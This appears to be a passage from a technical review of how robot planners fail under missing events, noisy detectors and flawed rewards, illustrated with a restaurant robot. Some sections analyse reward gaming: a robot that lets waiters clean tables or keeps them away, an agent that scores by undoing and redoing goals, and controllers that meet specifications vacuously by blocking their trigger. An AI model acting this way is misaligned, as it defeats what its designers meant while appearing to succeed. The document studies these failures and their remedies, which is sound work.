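*Detection errors.* Even an accurate detector raises many false alarms if the event is rare. In an example from Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, an office has 108 squares, and two of them have a coffee machine. The robot's coffee sensor is right 99% of the time, both at the machines and away from them. If every square is equally likely, a signal means coffee with probability

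(0.99 × 2) / (0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 106) ≈ 0.65.

With the same accuracy, a signal for a place that occupies a single square is correct only 48% of the time. This figure also depends on where the robot goes. If the robot spends a tenth of its steps at a coffee machine, a signal that it is there is correct 92% of the time.

A reward machine can make a single such error permanent, because its state depends on all earlier events. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen et al., 2024) gives the example of a robot that has to dig up gold and take it to a depot. The robot is 60% sure there is gold in a square that contains only pyrite. If the robot counts anything above 50% as gold, the reward machine moves on to the delivery stage and stays there.

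Keeping a probability for each machine state can still fail if the robot treats repeated guesses as independent. After three digs in that square, it would calculate a 1 − 0.4³ ≈ 94% probability of having gold, although the repeated digs gave it no new information and the probability should still be 60%. One of the methods Li and colleagues propose avoids this by training a model to estimate the reward machine's state from the whole history. This method needs the true rewards only during training.

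Parac and colleagues learn the reward machine itself from noisy detections. Their agents did about as well as agents with hand-written machines and better than agents with recurrent neural networks. They assume that the agent always knows whether a run has ended and whether it succeeded, for example because a person checks. Someone would therefore have to tell a robot that it had missed a customer's call.

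*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) calls rewards "consequentialist" if they depend only on the outcome and not on how it came about. Apart from action costs, the rewards in *Optimal by Design* are of this kind. Rewarding an event that RoboX can't influence does no harm, because it adds the same amount to every policy's total reward. But if RoboX could do the job itself, the reward may teach it to leave the work to others.

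The dirty table is a case of this. Suppose RoboX cannot make the table dirty again and has nothing more to earn once it is clean. With a reward of 100, a cost of 10 per attempt and γ = 0.98, the two policies have these values:

- clean until it works: (83.2 − 10) / (1 − 0.98 × 0.168) ≈ 87.6;
- do nothing: 16 / (1 − 0.98 × 0.84) ≈ 90.5.

The optimal policy is to wait for the waiter to clean the table, which takes more than six steps on average. This would not help an owner who bought the robot to relieve the waiters. The engineer could add a variable that records whether RoboX's action made the table clean, and give the reward only in that case. RoboX would then lose its chance of a reward whenever the waiter cleaned the table first, which might give it an incentive to keep waiters away.

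### The simulated restaurant

The evaluation of *Optimal by Design* could not reveal any of these failures. Over 100,000 simulated steps, the precomputed controller met more goals per step than a planner-based one, which planned for one open requirement at a time and followed each plan to the end unless an action became impossible. The tests varied the number of requirements and used actions that succeeded between 50% and 100% of the time.

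Elrakaiby and colleagues attribute the result to the precomputed controller, which accounts for the probabilities of events and never commits to an outdated plan. The planner had neither advantage, so the comparison does not show how the framework would perform against a planner that uses probabilities or replans more readily.

The simulator drew events from the model's own probabilities and showed both controllers the true state, so no event was missing from the model, no probability was wrong, and no detector failed. The score counted goals met and did not test whether the rewards matched what the designer meant. It would be very high for an agent that keeps undoing and redoing *x*, and zero for one that leaves the table clean.

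Making the model more complete would be hard because construction and solution times rose steeply with the number of states in the evaluation, a state explosion that Elrakaiby and colleagues acknowledge. Adding a yes-or-no variable for whether each table has closed would multiply the restaurant's 734,832 combinations by 16, to about 11.8 million. Making "closed" a tenth table status would instead give 1.12 million, but even the original number is too many for the prototype, which handles thousands.

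### Looking for obstacles

Requirements engineers can find missing events through obstacle analysis, in which they take each goal and ask what conditions would prevent the system from meeting it. *From Failure to Alignment* applies this method to failures of machine-learning systems, with automated braking as its example. Bad weather is an obstacle because it undermines the assumption that the camera can see the road. A pedestrian too small for the detector is a separate obstacle, which can occur in perfect weather and has different remedies. The engineer could add children to the training data, weaken the assumption about what the system can detect, or make the car brake when the detector is unsure.

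An obstacle analysis of RoboX's goal of taking two orders at once might list "the second table has closed" and "the second party has left". The engineer can then add an event for each. If the table closes with probability 0.01 per step and RoboX can see this, the value of waiting falls only from 158 to 156, but the policy gains an entry for the closed table, where the best action is to leave.

An engineer can also turn obstacles into rules. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) translates goal models into a rule language close to English, where an obstacle becomes a rule of the form "when this event happens, stop pursuing that goal". Such a rule would get RoboX moving without a new plan, but somebody has to think of the obstacle or see it happen. Software can suggest obstacles by comparing successful and failed runs,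 so RoboX may have to get stuck at least once.

### Updating probabilities at run time

Elrakaiby and colleagues suggest re-estimating probabilities from the robot's observations and then computing a new policy. Their prototype takes minutes to do this, so they expect it to handle probabilities that change over hours or days, but not over seconds or minutes.

How quickly re-estimation helps depends on what the robot considers possible. Suppose RoboX has seen the second table order on 20 of the last 100 steps and updates this fraction as it waits. After *n* steps without an order, its estimate is 20/(100 + *n*), which falls below the threshold only when *n* exceeds 280. At γ = 0.95, the discounted reward for the first order is almost zero by then.

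A robot that starts with a 10% probability that the table has closed gives up much sooner. Each step without an order raises that probability, and after 15 steps the best action is to leave. If the table has closed, RoboX earns about 46 points instead of nothing. If it is open, the option of giving up lowers the value of waiting by less than 1 point. Re-estimation helps here only because an engineer included closing in the model, so engineers still have to search for obstacles.

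Re-estimation can also fail for lack of data. If RoboX's estimate is too low, RoboX leaves immediately and collects no more data, like the agent that stops trying after a few early failures.

### Planning for the worst case

An engineer who cannot give a single probability may still be able to give a range. In a robust MDP, as *Qualitative Analysis of ω-Regular Objectives on Robust MDPs* (2025) defines it, each action in each state has a set of possible transition distributions. After the agent chooses an action, the environment picks any distribution from the set for that state and action. The planner looks for the policy with the best worst-case result.

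In the waiting example, the worst case is always the lowest *q* in the range. RoboX waits if the range is 0.1 to 0.3, because waiting is then worth at least 131, but it leaves at once and earns 100 if the range is 0 to 0.3. The wider range protects RoboX from the closed table even though the model has no event for closing, because closing has the same effect as *q* = 0. But if the table is open and *q* is 0.2, leaving is worth 58 points less than waiting. No range helps with an event that leads to a state the model does not contain, such as a burst pipe in the dining room.

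*Planning with Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) extends worst-case planning to temporal-logic tasks. Its models use ordinary probabilities where the engineer knows them and sets of possible next states elsewhere. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026) learns robust models from data and uses them to monitor a running system. In its experiments, these monitors were more accurate and more cautious than the alternatives, especially those that did not use a model.

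### Treating the reward as evidence

Another approach is to have the agent treat its reward as evidence of what the designer wanted, as in *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell and others, 2017). According to *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), the method assumes that designers tend to choose rewards that lead to good behaviour in the training environment. The agent infers which true rewards are consistent with that choice and plans to avoid states where those rewards differ. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that this reduced reward hacking in the original experiments, and that the system can also ask the user about the uncertain states.

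This could help with the dirty table. If the training restaurant had no waiters, "Table 1 becomes clean" and "RoboX cleans table 1" would have led to the same behaviour, so the robot could not tell which one the designer meant. In a restaurant with waiters, a cautious robot would clean the table rather than leave it to a waiter, because only that is sure to earn the reward under both readings.

Inverse reward design does not help with the closed table, because the reward there is correct. Two orders are worth 200 points to the owner, and RoboX is wrong only about whether the second order will come. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) has the same limitation. It reduces rewards where both the agent's models and the people judging the agent are uncertain, so it does nothing when a model is confident and wrong.

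### Controllers that break their own assumptions

In reactive synthesis, a program generates a controller from temporal-logic formulas, without rewards or event probabilities. The specification has the form "if the environment meets these assumptions, the system meets these guarantees". A common version, GR(1), allows "always eventually" assumptions and guarantees. For example, if the second table always eventually orders, RoboX must always eventually deliver two orders together. Once the second table has closed, the assumption is false, so the specification allows RoboX to do anything.

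The controller can also make the assumption false itself, satisfying the specification vacuously by preventing its trigger. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) describes two robots in a maze with six cells. One robot must keep visiting two opposite corners, on the assumption that the other robot keeps visiting the remaining two. A standard synthesis tool, slugs, produced a controller that moves the first robot into one of the other robot's corners and leaves it there forever. The other robot can no longer visit that corner, so the assumption is false and the specification is satisfied.

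Majumdar and colleagues therefore require the controller to be non-conflicting: it must always leave the environment able to meet its "always eventually" assumptions. Linear temporal logic cannot express this requirement, just as it cannot express the requirement that RoboX always be able to get back to its charger, so an engineer cannot add it to the guarantees. Their algorithm builds it into the synthesis instead, and its running time grows at the same rate as the standard method's.

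Engineers can also test a specification for this flaw. In *Realizability Is Not Enough*, Conner, Luzier and colleagues (2026) use an established check that removes the system's own restrictions and gives it an impossible goal. If the system can still win, it must be able to make an assumption fail. They also search each finished controller for deadlocks and for cycles from which it can never reach its goal. In six comparisons across four domains, only one way of specifying how to retry failed actions led to usable controllers every time. Another sometimes produced controllers that were formally correct but could get trapped in such cycles.

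If the environment breaks an assumption on its own, the engineer has to repair the specification. *INPROVF* (2025) uses language models for such repairs. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel, 2026) weakens the assumption until it fits what happened, and its case studies found repairs that kept every original guarantee. In one case, an arbiter shares a data bus between two devices, and its specification assumes that the bus is never locked. If the bus does get locked, the assumption can be weakened to "the bus is always eventually unlocked", and the arbiter can still meet all its guarantees.

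But keeping the wording of a guarantee is not always enough. Georgescu and colleagues also mention the weaker assumption "whenever the arbiter grants access, the bus is unlocked", which is logically equivalent to one of the guarantees, "whenever the bus is locked, the arbiter grants no access". An arbiter that breaks this guarantee therefore also breaks the assumption, and then it no longer has to meet any of its guarantees.

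Krishna, Mallik and Suman (2026), in *Adaptive Strategies for GR(1) Games*, prepare for broken assumptions. Their example is a vacuum robot that must keep visiting every room, assuming that all the doors keep opening. Their method computes a strategy in advance for every possible set of working doors, and none of these strategies may block a door. A monitor gives each door a score that returns to 1 whenever the door opens and shrinks at each step when it doesn't. The robot chooses among its strategies at random, with probabilities based on these scores. In tests on standard problems, the method settled on the right strategy within a few hundred steps.

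The score shrinks more slowly each time the door opens, so the robot takes longer to stop relying on a door that has opened many times. Suppose the score initially shrinks by 20% per step, and each opening reduces this rate by a tenth. The score falls below one half in 10 steps if the door jams after 10 openings, and in 82 steps if it jams after 30.

The method also assumes that the robot's actions do not affect which doors keep opening, as long as it blocks none of them. In a restaurant, however, customers may stop ordering if RoboX is slow. The monitor would then record no new orders from the table, without showing that RoboX had caused this.
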